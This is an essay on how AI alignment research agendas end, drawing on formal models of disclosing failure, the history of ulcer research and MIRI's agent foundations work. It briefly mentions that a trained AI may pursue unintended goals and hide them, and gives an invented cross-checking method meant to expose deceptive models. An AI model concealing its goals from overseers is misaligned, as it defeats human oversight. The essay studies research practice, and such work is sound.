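# How AI safety research agendas end: stopping quietly or announcing failure with reasons

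## What a research agenda is and how one can end

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, even as the systems become more capable than the people who supervise them. Researchers worry that a system trained to score well may come to pursue something other than what its trainers wanted, and that a capable enough system could hide this. Alignment is the core of the wider field of AI safety. Arb Research, a group that compiles a yearly map of the field, defined AI safety in 2025 as technical work to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects on the world.

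AI safety is a young field with little evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI capabilities are growing quickly, while evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. The current science of trustworthy AI does not fully cover those risks, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of AI scientists from several countries.

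The systems under study also change. In 2019 prominent researchers were still debating whether an AI could ever come to understand human values, because the leading systems of the time learned by trial and error in simulated environments. Language models learn first from huge quantities of human writing, and they gained much of that understanding from it. Transformer's 2026 overview, *No, alignment isn’t solved*, recounts this change and identifies the oversight of systems smarter than their overseers as the hardest remaining problem.

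Alignment researchers have to bet on what the problem is, which methods bear on it and what kind of AI will matter, because they can seldom start from a settled problem. A research agenda is such a bet shared by several people. One compiler of the *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, the 2023 edition of the map, recalled that when he entered the field, people warned him it was "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it had no agreed problems or methods. Five years later, he wrote, the live agendas had changed completely.

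### What makes something an agenda

The Shallow Review's *Methodology*, which accompanies the 2025 edition, has the fullest working definition of a research agenda. It treats an agenda as an abstraction that spans several papers and organisations, and a paper or an organisation can belong to more than one. A set of papers may form an agenda because they share similar methods, similar aims, or the same leaders and collaborators. Arb Research also gives the agendas in the review a "theory of change", a short account of how success would make AI safer. Data filtering is one of about 70 agendas in the edition. Its theory of change is that a model will not acquire a dangerous skill if developers remove dangerous material from the text it learns from.

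A research agenda is a line of work, often across several papers and groups, with a shared method or aim and an explanation of how the work would reduce risk from AI. The explanation matters as much as the method, because two groups can use the same technique but explain differently how it would reduce risk, and one explanation can fail while the technique remains useful.

Agendas differ greatly in how much anyone directs them. The compilers place Anthropic's Circuits work, an effort to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, at the coherent end. At the other end they place "iterative alignment", the routine work of adjusting models by correcting their outputs. They estimate that it occupies more than 500 full-time workers, and they call it leaderless. The people behind Circuits could announce that they had stopped, and readers would know what had ended. Iterative alignment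 has nobody who could make that announcement, so it could end only as people gradually stopped working on it.

### How agendas end

An invented example can illustrate the ways an agenda might end. Suppose six researchers at a small nonprofit work on "twin auditing". They train two copies of a model on separate data, have each copy check the other's answers, and raise an alarm when they disagree. Their theory of change is that models trained separately are unlikely to deceive people in the same way, so disagreement will expose deception. The group publishes four papers, with encouraging results on small models.

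In quiet abandonment, work on an agenda stops and its proponents don't announce it. This leaves less of a record than any other ending. In the fourth paper on twin auditing, the researchers promise larger experiments. None appear, and two years later the researchers are publishing on other subjects while the nonprofit's website still lists the project as current. An outsider cannot tell whether the work has ended, is moving slowly or is being done privately. The Shallow Review, which lists inactive agendas each year, contacted people from most of the silent ones in case it had missed something.

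In a bare announcement, the proponents say that the agenda has stopped or failed but don't explain why in enough detail for others to check. For example, the researcher who led the twin auditing papers might mention in a forum comment that the group tried to scale the method up, that it didn't work, and that everyone has moved on. Readers would then know the project's status, but not whether the twins failed to disagree, disagreed about everything, or cost too much to train.

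An explicit retraction also gives reasons that others can check. In this case, the group reports that it planted errors in 200 answers and that both twins missed the same error in 150 of them. It attributes this to overlap between the two sets of training data and concludes that twin auditing is unpromising. It releases the test answers and the code, so anyone who doubts the conclusion can rerun the test. "Retraction" is a loose term here, since nobody withdraws the four papers.

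A group that deprioritises an agenda moves its effort elsewhere without claiming that the agenda is worthless. For example, four of the six researchers join a project on monitoring, which they expect to produce useful results sooner, and write that they would be glad to see someone else continue with twins.

An agenda can also seem to disappear when its work continues under a new name or as part of a larger project. A large company might build the disagreement alarm into its monitoring software as one check among a dozen and call it "cross-model verification". Someone who searched for "twin auditing" would then find nothing recent and could wrongly conclude that the idea had failed. Changes to a survey's categories can cause the same mistake. The 2025 Shallow Review split and merged many of its own categories, and it warns that its taxonomy is specific to that year.

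Last, the team may close. The nonprofit loses its main funder and dissolves, and the six researchers go to four different employers. The nonprofit may well announce its closure publicly and thank its staff and donors, but it need not say whether twin auditing works.

These categories overlap because some concern what people say and others concern what happens to the work. For example, a team that closes may leave behind a full, explicit retraction, or it may have quietly abandoned the agenda a year earlier. Understanding a real case therefore requires finding out both where the effort went and what the agenda's owners told everyone else.

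In some other fields, as in alignment, outsiders have to infer whether a line of research has ended. Chatelain and Ralf (2018), in *Publish and Perish*, list signs that a theory in macroeconomics has died: current research no longer cites it, no recent doctoral thesis builds on it, nobody uses it for policy advice, and it disappears from textbooks until mostly historians mention it. Interest may fade suddenly or gradually, and a few theories come back. Most of these signs take years to appear, so they are a poor guide in alignment, where agendas can be completely replaced within five years.

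Chatelain and Ralf also supply short "obituary notices" for theories that flourished in the 1980s. Their notice for monetarism, which held that governments should fight inflation by controlling the quantity of money, gives a technical reason: estimates of the speed at which money changes hands turned out to be unstable. The reason they give for the end of a French and Belgian school that modelled economies in disequilibrium is social, in that the school found no allies among economists in the United States. Real business cycle theory, which denied that monetary policy has any effect, has no notice. Chatelain and Ralf suspect that central banks, as large employers of economists, could not go on hiring people who saw no use for central banks. They add that other economists regard the theory that replaced it as its continuation. The missing notice could therefore mean either that economists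 rejected real business cycle theory or that they absorbed it into its successor, and the record does not settle which.

### Why people stop

How an agenda ends is separate from why it ends, and outsiders most need to know why. Four reasons recur, and they support very different conclusions.

One is that the approach is a dead end, meaning it cannot reach its goal however much work anyone puts in. This is a claim about the approach itself, so if true, it holds for every other group as well. It is also the hardest to establish, because a team has usually shown only that one version failed under one set of conditions. The invented result about shared errors is strong evidence against twins with overlapping training data, but much weaker evidence against twins whose data have nothing in common. A proof that no version could work would be a different and much rarer kind of result.

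A team may instead stop because progress is too slow for the time available. That judgement depends on both the team's view of the approach and its forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive. A reader who expects more time, or who has ten times the staff, can accept every fact the team reports and still reasonably continue the work. If the team doesn't state its forecast, readers are likely to think it stopped because of a flaw in the method rather than a lack of time.

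A team may also stop because something else looks better. It might leave twin auditing because monitoring has become more promising, even if twin auditing is as promising as it was a year ago. If monitoring later disappoints, twin auditing deserves a second look, but only people who know why the team stopped will think to give it one.

Finally, an agenda may have lost its people or funding. An outsider can learn almost nothing about the approach from this alone, though people sometimes leave because they have privately lost faith in it. The direction in which researchers drift is also weak evidence. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a critical postmortem of the field, John Wentworth argues that selection effects favour people who do easy things, whether or not those are the right things to work on, though he grants that they may turn out to be. If the effect is as strong as he believes, researchers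 may be leaving an agenda merely because it is difficult.

Philosophers of science make similar distinctions. Imre Lakatos described science as a contest between research programmes, each with a core of ideas that its adherents protect. A programme "degenerates" when it stops producing new successes. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) separates several conditions that can look alike from outside. A rival may have overtaken the programme. Its own predictions or methods may be bad. Researchers may have explored it completely. Or it may be merely stagnant, with empirical progress blocked by limits on the available evidence that no one can control, while the theory remains too valuable to drop and has no competitor.

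Alignment work on AI systems more capable than any yet built could stagnate in this sense. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field was still working "on easy mode" because its models were not really superhuman. An agenda designed for superhuman models could go years without a decisive test, and a lack of results in that time would be poor evidence of a dead end.

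A person may also stop because the problem seems to be under control, a reason that fits none of the four neatly. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will suffice and saw no point in more speculative alignment work. To an outsider, his departure would look the same as that of a researcher who had despaired.

### How this differs from retracting a paper

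Journals have a formal procedure for retracting papers, but it doesn't cover whole research agendas. *Retraction Guidelines* (2019), from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), advises editors to consider retracting a paper when they have clear evidence that its findings are unreliable, whether through misconduct or honest error, or when it involves plagiarism or unethical research. The notice should state who is retracting the paper and why. COPE revised the guidelines in 2025, and editors should now publish a notice as soon as they are convinced of a serious flaw, even if the paper's authors will not cooperate, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

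Editors also have milder options than retraction. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* lists corrections, for small errors that don't change the conclusions, and "expressions of concern", for serious doubts that the evidence cannot yet settle. Under the same guidelines, a systematic review's reliance on retracted content for its conclusions is a ground for retracting the review.

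Almost none of this applies to agendas. Journals don't publish agendas, so no editor can act when an agenda's proponents stay silent. An agenda can also fail without any single claim being false. All four papers on twin auditing could be correct, including the encouraging results on small models, even though those results did not lead to the expected safeguard. A student who finds the third paper sees no warning on it, and a later paper that takes twin auditing for granted has no warning either. No rule requires researchers who change subject to say anything about the agenda they left.

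Retraction notices can omit the reasons for a retraction even though the rules ask for explicit ones. Nancy Chescheir, chair of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), complained to Retraction Watch that a notice will sometimes say only that the paper has been retracted, when readers need to know what is wrong with it.

### What it would mean for the field to learn

It is hard to observe whether the field has learned something, since nobody can inspect the beliefs of a few thousand researchers. But we can observe whether people outside the original team act differently afterwards, and there are four signs to look for.

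- Others avoid repeating the work. A group that was about to train its own twins reads of the failure and does something else. This is awkward to document, because experiments that nobody ran leave no trace. The opposite is easier to find: a later team that spends a year on the same failure without knowing of the earlier one.
- Others can check the reason. They rerun the test with the planted errors, or find a fault in it. Published checks may be scarce whatever a team discloses: the compilers of the Shallow Review found technical critiques of agendas somewhat rare, though they think they missed many.
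- Someone attacks the stated obstacle. A new paper names the overlap in training data as the problem and tries to remove it.
- Newcomers can tell what is live. A student choosing a first project can find out from public sources that the twin auditing group has stopped. In 2023 the compilers of the *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* thought the field had no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why, what is renamed".

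Announcing that an agenda has ended, without giving a reason, can be enough for a newcomer, and often for a group that was about to repeat the work. But people can check the reason or work on the obstacle only if somebody has stated the reason. If an explicit retraction does better at all, it should do better on these two signs.

Avoidance is also the only sign that can mislead. If twins with fully separate data would have worked, the announcement leads everyone to give up a sound approach because of a misleading failure. This is false abandonment, and until someone checks the stated reason, it looks the same as researchers rightly avoiding an approach that doesn't work.

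## Formal models of sharing and hiding failure

Economists have modelled how researchers repeat work when they don't hear about each other's failures. Philosophers have modelled how hearing about failures can lead researchers to give up sound approaches too soon. These models are far simpler than any real field, but they show which assumptions lead to which result, so we can ask whether alignment research meets those assumptions.

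### Why rivals hide dead ends

Commercial rivals have an obvious motive to hide failures. A drug company that finds a compound toxic gains nothing by telling a competitor still testing it, and the competitor is less of a threat elsewhere while it is busy with the compound. Akcigit and Liu (2016) built a model around this motive in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, having described the motive at length in a 2013 working version.

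In the model, two firms can each work on one of two lines of research at a time. The first firm to complete the safe line is certain to win a modest prize. The risky line may lead to a much larger prize or to a dead end, and a firm finds out which only by finishing the work. Both firms start on the risky line because its expected value is higher.

Discoveries arrive at random, and one firm makes them faster than the other. A firm has to patent or publish a success to collect the prize, so successes are public, but dead ends and each firm's choice of research line are private. A firm that leaves a line cannot return to it. Akcigit and Liu also assume that a dead end takes as long to discover, on average, as a success. A firm therefore learns nothing from its own lack of results, and all its doubts about the risky line come from watching its rival.

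Akcigit and Liu prove that a planner who directed both firms and could see everything they found would keep both on the risky line until one of them discovered what it held, share the news at once, and then move both to the safe line. Splitting the firms between the two lines would never do better. They also show that competition does no harm when the only line available has a known prize, so the harm comes from combining competition with uncertainty.

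When the firms compete over both lines, a firm that hits a dead end moves to the safe line and keeps quiet. It then has the safe line to itself while its rival keeps working on the dead end. Akcigit and Liu call the rival's wasted effort the dead-end inefficiency.

The rival knows that this could be happening. Each month without an announced success makes it more likely that the other firm has found a dead end and slipped away. If the risky line had a chance p of being good at the start, and the other firm makes discoveries at a rate of λ per month, then after t months of silence the chance has fallen to

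p / (1 + (1 − p)λt).

Akcigit and Liu illustrate this with figures loosely based on the drug industry. The risky drug has a 17% chance of existing, and the faster firm makes discoveries at a rate of 0.065 a month. After 36 months of silence, the slower firm's estimate has dropped to just under 6%, and it switches to the safe line. It leaves even if the risky line is good and neither firm has found anything wrong with it, which is the early-switching inefficiency. The faster firm never leaves without a discovery, because it expects fewer results from its slower rival and so learns less from the rival's silence.

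A firm can also learn from what its rival works on next. If the slower firm patents something from the safe line before month 36, the faster firm can be sure that the risky line is a dead end, because nothing else would have made its rival leave so early. After month 36 the same patent is uninformative, since the slower firm might have become discouraged. Similarly, outsiders can rarely tell from researchers' later work whether an alignment agenda reached a dead end, because people leave agendas for many other reasons.

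In the drug example, firms' silence about dead ends raises average spending per successful risky drug from $382 million under the planner to $499 million. It also raises the work put into the risky line per drug from 11 years to 14.9. The slower firm spends an average of 9.6 months repeating a rival's dead end, and the faster firm spends 11.4 months.

Even a tiny incentive can keep firms silent. They have no reason to hide a dead end if the safe line is worth nothing, but if it is worth one dollar more than it costs, they hide every dead end, and the total loss is $19.3 million, or 12% of what the planner would have achieved. This result assumes that a firm gets nothing for disclosing a dead end. A little goodwill towards the rival would outweigh the dollar. In real research too, a small incentive can prevent disclosure when disclosure brings no reward.

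Nearly all of that loss comes from repeating dead ends, and only about $24,000 comes from early switching. Akcigit and Liu still warn against dismissing this second problem, because their calculations leave out the consumers who would have to wait longer for the drug.

Akcigit and Liu propose paying firms to report failures. Firms could not easily sell this information to each other directly, because a buyer who has inspected it no longer needs to pay. Instead, both firms deposit money with a mediator, and a firm that proves it has found a dead end collects a payment from its rival. The payment must be large enough that the firm reports immediately, but both firms must still prefer the scheme to competing without it. When the safe line is worth $1 million more than it costs, a payment of about $0.5 million to the slower firm or $0.2 million to the faster one is enough to recover $19.6 million.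 The slower firm gets more because its report brings a stronger competitor onto the safe line. Akcigit and Liu do not claim that the scheme is practical, since the right payments depend on details that nobody would know outside the model.

The scheme also requires proof that a dead end is real. If firms were paid for unsupported announcements, a firm could invent a dead end to collect the payment, and might also lead its rival to abandon a good line of research. Akcigit and Liu therefore assume that firms can back their reports with data, which makes the reports closer to explicit retractions.

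Applied to alignment, the model probably exaggerates the motive to hide a dead end and leaves out other reasons for not reporting one. Alignment groups aren't racing for a patent, and many would be delighted if somebody else solved the problem, but they do compete for grants, staff and credit. Even a group that wishes its rivals well must find time to write up a failure, and may worry about the consequences of admitting error.

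Openness sometimes works well. Akcigit and Liu describe the Polymath Project, in which the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone to help solve an open problem on his blog. Twenty-seven people posted more than 800 comments, including their failed ideas, and solved the problem in 37 days. Akcigit and Liu attribute the speed to nobody having to repeat anyone else's dead end. This is a single case, with no secret team for comparison. Mathematics also suits sharing failures unusually well, because other people can often check quickly whether an idea really fails.

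The model gives its firms an even greater advantage, because they are never wrong about a dead end. It therefore rules out, by assumption, the possibility that disclosure leads someone to abandon an approach that would have worked. Studying that risk requires a model in which honest results can be misleading.

### How shared results can end a good approach

When researchers can learn whether a method works only by working on it, they face something like what statisticians call a bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a gambler chooses between two slot machines that pay out at different rates. She can learn about a machine only by playing it, and every play on the worse machine costs her money. If the better machine happens to pay badly at first, she may leave it and never discover her mistake.

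In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman gives an example of four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment and a new one. Doctors already understand the old treatment, so further work on it reveals nothing about whether the new one is better. The researchers put the chance that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment she thinks is probably better, so only the last two try the new one.

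Suppose that the new treatment really is better, but the two researchers who try it both get mildly discouraging results. Each result had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. All four researchers see both results and correctly update their probabilities that the new treatment is better, to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Everyone now thinks the old treatment is probably better, so nobody tries the new one again and they get no new evidence that could change their minds.

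This bad luck happens 16% of the time. It would have done less damage if the researchers had talked less. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have put the chance at about 0.56 and run another experiment. Nobody in the example lies or reasons badly, but the community loses the better treatment because it gets evidence about that treatment only while somebody keeps using it.

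Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. He arranged the researchers in three patterns. In a ring, each researcher sees only the results of two neighbours. A wheel adds a central researcher who shares results with everyone in the ring. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. He made the new option better, gave the researchers random starting beliefs, and ran each simulation 10,000 times. A run ended when everyone had given up the new option or everyone was more than 99.99% sure of it.

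The ring reached the truth most often and the complete network least often, with the wheel in between. In a ring, a run of bad results discourages only a few people, and others keep testing. But good results also spread slowly there, and the complete network was much faster when it did reach the truth.

Zollman simulated every possible network of up to six people to test whether the danger lies in one researcher having too much influence, as the wheel might suggest. Among the six-person networks, the share of possible links present predicted failure better than any other common measure, and uneven connections did not predict it at all. A field without a dominant laboratory could therefore still settle too early if everyone reads everyone else.

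If the old option is better, every network in the model eventually settles on it, and more sharing only speeds this up. So sharing a failure is risky only when the failed approach was sound, and the people reading about the failure don't know whether it was.

### The bacterial theory of ulcers

In 2010 Zollman gave a historical example of a whole community settling on the wrong option. In the late nineteenth century, some researchers proposed that bacteria caused peptic ulcers, while others blamed stomach acid. Šešelja and Straßer's *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* summarises the usual history, in which researchers pursued both ideas until 1954 without a decisive success or a serious refutation for either.

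That year a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer published a study of stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. He found no bacteria living there and concluded that earlier sightings had come from contamination. Most researchers then dropped the bacterial theory. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success. He could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him.

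In 1979 Robin Warren saw bacteria in a human stomach. He and Barry Marshall later argued that a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, was the main cause of ulcers. Their colleagues were so sceptical that Marshall drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. The two men won a Nobel Prize in 2005. Palmer's mistake was understandable, because he relied on a stain that shows this bacterium poorly, and the silver stain that would have revealed it was used mainly for nerve tissue.

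In this version, the story is a warning about explicit retractions as well as bare announcements. Palmer gave his colleagues evidence from a large study, and the flaw was in a technique that others could have varied. Checkable evidence protects a field only if somebody checks it, and a large, careful study may make readers feel they don't need to.

This account of the ulcer case may be wrong, however. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease and its relevance*, used digital text analysis to study what researchers had written about the causes of ulcers in the decade before Palmer's paper. They found that the field had abandoned the bacterial theory before he published. They conclude that the case doesn't show the harm of sharing results too freely, and they suspect that other historical examples will be hard to find.

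If they are right, researchers still gave up a sound idea about ulcers, but did so without a famous negative result to prompt them, so the case no longer supports Zollman's explanation. The argument against easy sharing would then rest mostly on simulations.

### How narrow the effect is

Those simulations are sensitive to their settings. In Zollman's version, the old option succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, and each researcher makes 1,000 attempts per round. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the model with many other values (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017).

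With ten researchers, raising the new option's success rate to 51% shrank the ring's advantage over the complete network to less than two percentage points, and at 52.5% the advantage disappeared. Adding researchers also reduced the ring's advantage. With 100 people and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the better option but took an average of 1,977 rounds, while the complete network found it 99.12% of the time and took an average of 20. Few fields would accept that much delay to remove an error rate below 1%.

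Hiding results helps only when researchers are few, each batch of data is small and the options are hard to tell apart. Otherwise, Rosenstock and colleagues found that less sharing only slowed researchers down. They never saw full sharing make researchers more accurate in this model, only faster. In a related model, where researchers sometimes test an option they think is worse, full sharing could also produce better results.

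Alignment may well fall inside the narrow range. An agenda can consist of half a dozen people and a few experiments on small AI models, and nobody can yet test directly how a method will perform on systems far more capable than today's. Rosenstock and colleagues stress that formal models match real communities only loosely, so this is only a guess. Still, it would be rash to assume that alignment has as much evidence to share as a field with hundreds of researchers and large trials.

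How much mistakes in this range matter depends on what Zollman's payoffs represent. If they represent the success rates of two treatments that differ by one success in a thousand, patients lose very little when doctors choose the worse one. But the payoffs can also represent experimental results that bear on whether a theory is true, and experiments may distinguish two theories only slightly even when a great deal depends on which is right. The second reading seems to fit alignment better.

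Even within the range, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than withholding data. Some researchers could stubbornly keep testing an option that looks unpromising, or explore both options whatever they believe. The field could also demand more data before it accepts or rejects an approach. All of these let people use every result. For a failed alignment agenda, that would mean publishing the failure along with a clear account of how much the team tested.

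A field needs some researchers to persist after a failure, but it also needs them to stop eventually. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* evaluates ways to keep researchers working on several approaches for a time. According to its abstract, these methods can also delay agreement on a theory that works. In Zollman's 2010 simulations, very stubborn researchers who also saw few of each other's results often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds.

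### When it is reasonable to leave

The researchers in Zollman's model always work on whatever looks best at the moment. Zollman compares this with the philosopher Larry Laudan's rule that scientists should choose the theory with the greatest expected ability to solve problems. If everybody in a small field follows this rule, a run of bad luck can leave nobody working on a sound approach, even though the rule sounds like good advice for one person.

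Lakatos gave scientists more room to persist. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he distinguished a programme's "negative heuristic", which directs criticism away from its core ideas, from its "positive heuristic", which guides how adherents develop everything around the core. A failed prediction alone is therefore no reason to abandon a programme, since adherents can change a surrounding assumption and try again.

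Lakatos judged changes to a research programme by whether they led to new predictions that held up. In the invented case of twin auditing, the researchers might blame the shared errors on overlapping training data and predict that twins with separate data would catch most of them. If the prediction held, the programme would be progressive. If the twins still failed, and the researchers explained away each failure without predicting anything new, the programme would be degenerating.

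Lakatos thought the case for leaving a research programme was strong when it was degenerating while a rival made successful new predictions and also explained what the old programme got right. Even then, he thought a scientist could reasonably stay, because a degenerating programme might recover. He asked only that those who stayed not deny its poor record or deceive themselves about the risk.

Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, objected in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (edited by Lakatos and Musgrave) that this permission has no time limit. If a programme may recover after ten bad years, it may also recover after eleven, so someone can stay for life without breaking a rule. Any deadline Lakatos added would have been arbitrary and might have fallen just before a recovery. On the usual history of ulcers, a limit of twenty years after Palmer's study would have ended the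 bacterial theory shortly before Warren found his bacteria.

Feyerabend's objection is hard to answer if we want a rule that tells each researcher when to quit. Lakatos replied that judging a programme is different from telling people what to do about it. That reply works better for a community than for an individual. A field needs most people to be able to see how badly an approach is doing, while a few who know the record carry on. It doesn't need everyone to leave at once, and Zollman's model suggests that it should avoid this. A team that stops can supply the record by publishing its reasons, without claiming that everyone else must stop.

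### A worked illustration

A simple sum can combine the savings from disclosure with the risk of false abandonment. The numbers here are invented for illustration and are not estimates for any real agenda. Suppose that a team has given up on an approach and is deciding whether to announce it. Compared with silence, the gain to the field is

s·c − w − q·d·V.

Here s is the number of other groups that the announcement puts off, c is the work each of them saves, and w is the work of writing the announcement. The product s·c is the repeated work that Akcigit and Liu worry about. In the last term, which covers Zollman's worry, q is the chance that the approach was sound, V is the value of making it work, and d is how much the announcement lowers the chance that anyone ever makes it work if it was sound.

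Let c be 2 researcher-years, q be 0.1 and V be 100 researcher-years. A bare announcement takes little time to write and deters five groups, but also nearly everyone who might have rescued the approach. An announcement with reasons takes half a researcher-year to write. One of the five groups reads the reasons, sees that its own version avoids the problem, and goes ahead.

| | Bare announcement | Announcement with reasons |
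|---|---|---|
| Groups put off (s) | 5 | 4 |
| Work saved (s·c) | 10 | 8 |
| Cost of writing (w) | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Drop in the chance of success (d) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Expected loss from false abandonment (q·d·V) | 9 | 3 |
| Gain over silence | 0.95 | 4.5 |

Both kinds of announcement are better than silence, and announcing with reasons comes out 3.55 researcher-years ahead of announcing without them. An announcement with reasons saves less work and takes longer to write, but it reduces the expected loss from false abandonment by six researcher-years.

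The order depends heavily on q, the chance that the approach was sound.

| Chance the approach was sound (q) | Gain from a bare announcement | Gain from reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.05 | 7.2 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 4.5 |
| 15% | −3.55 | 3 |
| 30% | −17.05 | −1.5 |

When q is below about 4%, a bare announcement is better than giving reasons, because the approach is almost certainly a dead end and the field does best to get everyone out with as little effort as possible. Above about 11%, a bare announcement does more harm than silence, but giving reasons is still worthwhile until q reaches 25%. Above 25%, silence is better than either, although a team that gives its approach so good a chance should probably describe its decision as deprioritisation rather than failure.

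Changing other values can also reverse the order. If q stays at 10%, the bare announcement is better when success is worth less than about 41 researcher-years, or when each group that stays away saves more than 5.55 researcher-years. It is also better if writing up the reasons takes more than 4.05 researcher-years, which is conceivable if the team would have to run new experiments to explain its failure.

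The most doubtful number is d. The example assumes that giving reasons cuts d from 0.9 to 0.3, because readers can find a flaw or work around the obstacle. If reasons cut it only to 0.66, the bare announcement would have a slightly larger gain. Reasons might even raise d, since a study of 1,000 patients is harder to ignore than a vague forum comment. If a detailed report deterred all five groups and left d at 0.9, its gain would be only 0.5, less than that of the bare announcement. If Rosenstock and colleagues' results for large, well-informed communities applied, d might be small for both kinds of announcement, and the extra writing would achieve little. The case for giving reasons is therefore strongest in a small field with little evidence, provided that its members read and test the reasons.

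The calculation also leaves out the harm silence can do. In Akcigit and Liu's model, firms leave good research lines partly because a rival's silence might be hiding a dead end. If alignment teams reliably announced their failures, outsiders would have less reason to take a gap between papers as a sign of failure. That benefit would come from teams disclosing failures as a general habit, so a calculation about a single announcement doesn't include it.

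The sum also does not separate the team's time from other groups' time. The team that gives reasons spends half a researcher-year, and other groups save eight. Silence takes none of the team's time, a bare announcement takes 0.05 researcher-years and an explicit retraction takes 0.5, so a team that counts only its own time ranks the options in the reverse of the field's order. A funder could change that ranking by paying for the half-year of writing before the team moves on.

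## MIRI: a failure announced without the research being shown

In December 2020 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced that its largest research effort of the previous few years had mostly failed. MIRI had kept the work private and did not publish it with the announcement. Outsiders learned a little about why the effort had ended but could not check it, so this was close to a bare announcement.

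MIRI had changed its mind before. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. He concluded he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. MIRI (2024) recounts this history in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* and dates its focus on agent foundations to 2013.

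### Agent foundations and logical induction

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what it means for a system to reason and act well. MIRI published its first agenda for this work in 2014. In the text reproduced in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, MIRI argued that theorists could already do research that would make it easier to design aligned systems smarter than humans.

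Textbook models of decision-making put the agent outside its world, like someone playing a video game. The player can know everything about the game, and nothing in the game can change how the player thinks. A real AI would be part of the world and smaller than it. It would have to reason about itself, and some of its parts might work against others. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) calls these problems embedded agency.

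Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wanted the solutions to bring what MIRI called deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. He did not expect them to be blueprints for safe AI. His example was his own confusion at ten about adding eight to infinity, which he had resolved by twenty because he had learned concepts that even the best mathematicians of 1700 lacked. He hoped to find concepts that would clear up similar confusion about words like "optimisation", so that whoever eventually built powerful AI could see the problem clearly.

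MIRI worked on problems such as logical uncertainty. In *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant listed it among the central difficulties of modelling a world that has no sharp boundary with the agent.

The definition of a square root determines whether the trillionth digit of the square root of 2 is a 7. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner with unlimited time to work out such facts. It gives probability 1 to everything that follows from the axioms and 0 to everything that contradicts them, so it allows only those two answers here. A person who hasn't done the calculation would sensibly say about 10%, since there are ten digits and no reason to favour any of them. The standard theory cannot explain why 10% is a better answer than 60%, or how the number should change after an hour of partial calculation. Any real AI would face the same problem,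 because it would often have to act before working out everything that follows from what it knows.

Garrabrant and his colleagues at MIRI proposed an answer in 2016 called logical induction. They imagined a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and its current price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. Each day a theorem prover settles a few more statements. The traders are computer programs that run reasonably fast, and they buy and sell shares whenever they detect a pattern of mistakes in the prices.

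A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices none of these traders can exploit. On any day, there are many ways to mark the unsettled statements true or false without contradicting anything proved so far. A trader exploits the market if its losses never exceed some fixed amount under any of these markings, while its possible gains grow without limit.

Two trades show how this rule forces prices to be reasonable. Suppose the market charges $0.60 for "the digit is even" and also $0.60 for "the digit is odd". A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.20 and pays out $1, earning $0.20 whatever the digit is. Suppose instead that the market charges $0.30 for "this digit is a 7" for one distant digit after another. A trader who sells all these shares pays out on about one in ten and earns an average of $0.20 per share. If it keeps only a few bets open at a time, its risk stays limited while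 its profits keep growing. A logical inductor therefore cannot make either mistake forever. Its prices for the digits must approach $0.10 unless some fast program can find a pattern in the digits, in which case the prices must come to reflect that pattern.

The definition allows early mistakes, because a trader can make unlimited money only if the opportunities never end. It also gives no date by which the prices will be good. The MIRI team proved that a computer program can meet the definition, but the program they described is far too slow for practical use.

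Soares was excited about the theory because, a few years earlier, he and his colleagues could not write down any way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, even in principle. He added that it was only part of an answer, and that machine learning researchers had no practical use for it. Outsiders could at least see what MIRI was attempting. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), a guide for donors, describes the work as finding places where current models of agents fail and trying to improve those models.

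Anyone with the training can check whether the theorems about logical induction hold, but checking whether they bring anyone closer to safe AI is much harder, because the expected benefit was clearer thinking among future developers. Agent foundations research could therefore produce correct results for years without anyone being able to show whether it was achieving its purpose.

### The private programme of 2017

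MIRI (2017) told donors that it was starting to explore new research directions while continuing with agent foundations. MIRI later described 2017 as a big transitional year, because the new projects depended much more on hands-on programming. It began recruiting software engineers, including Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell developer.

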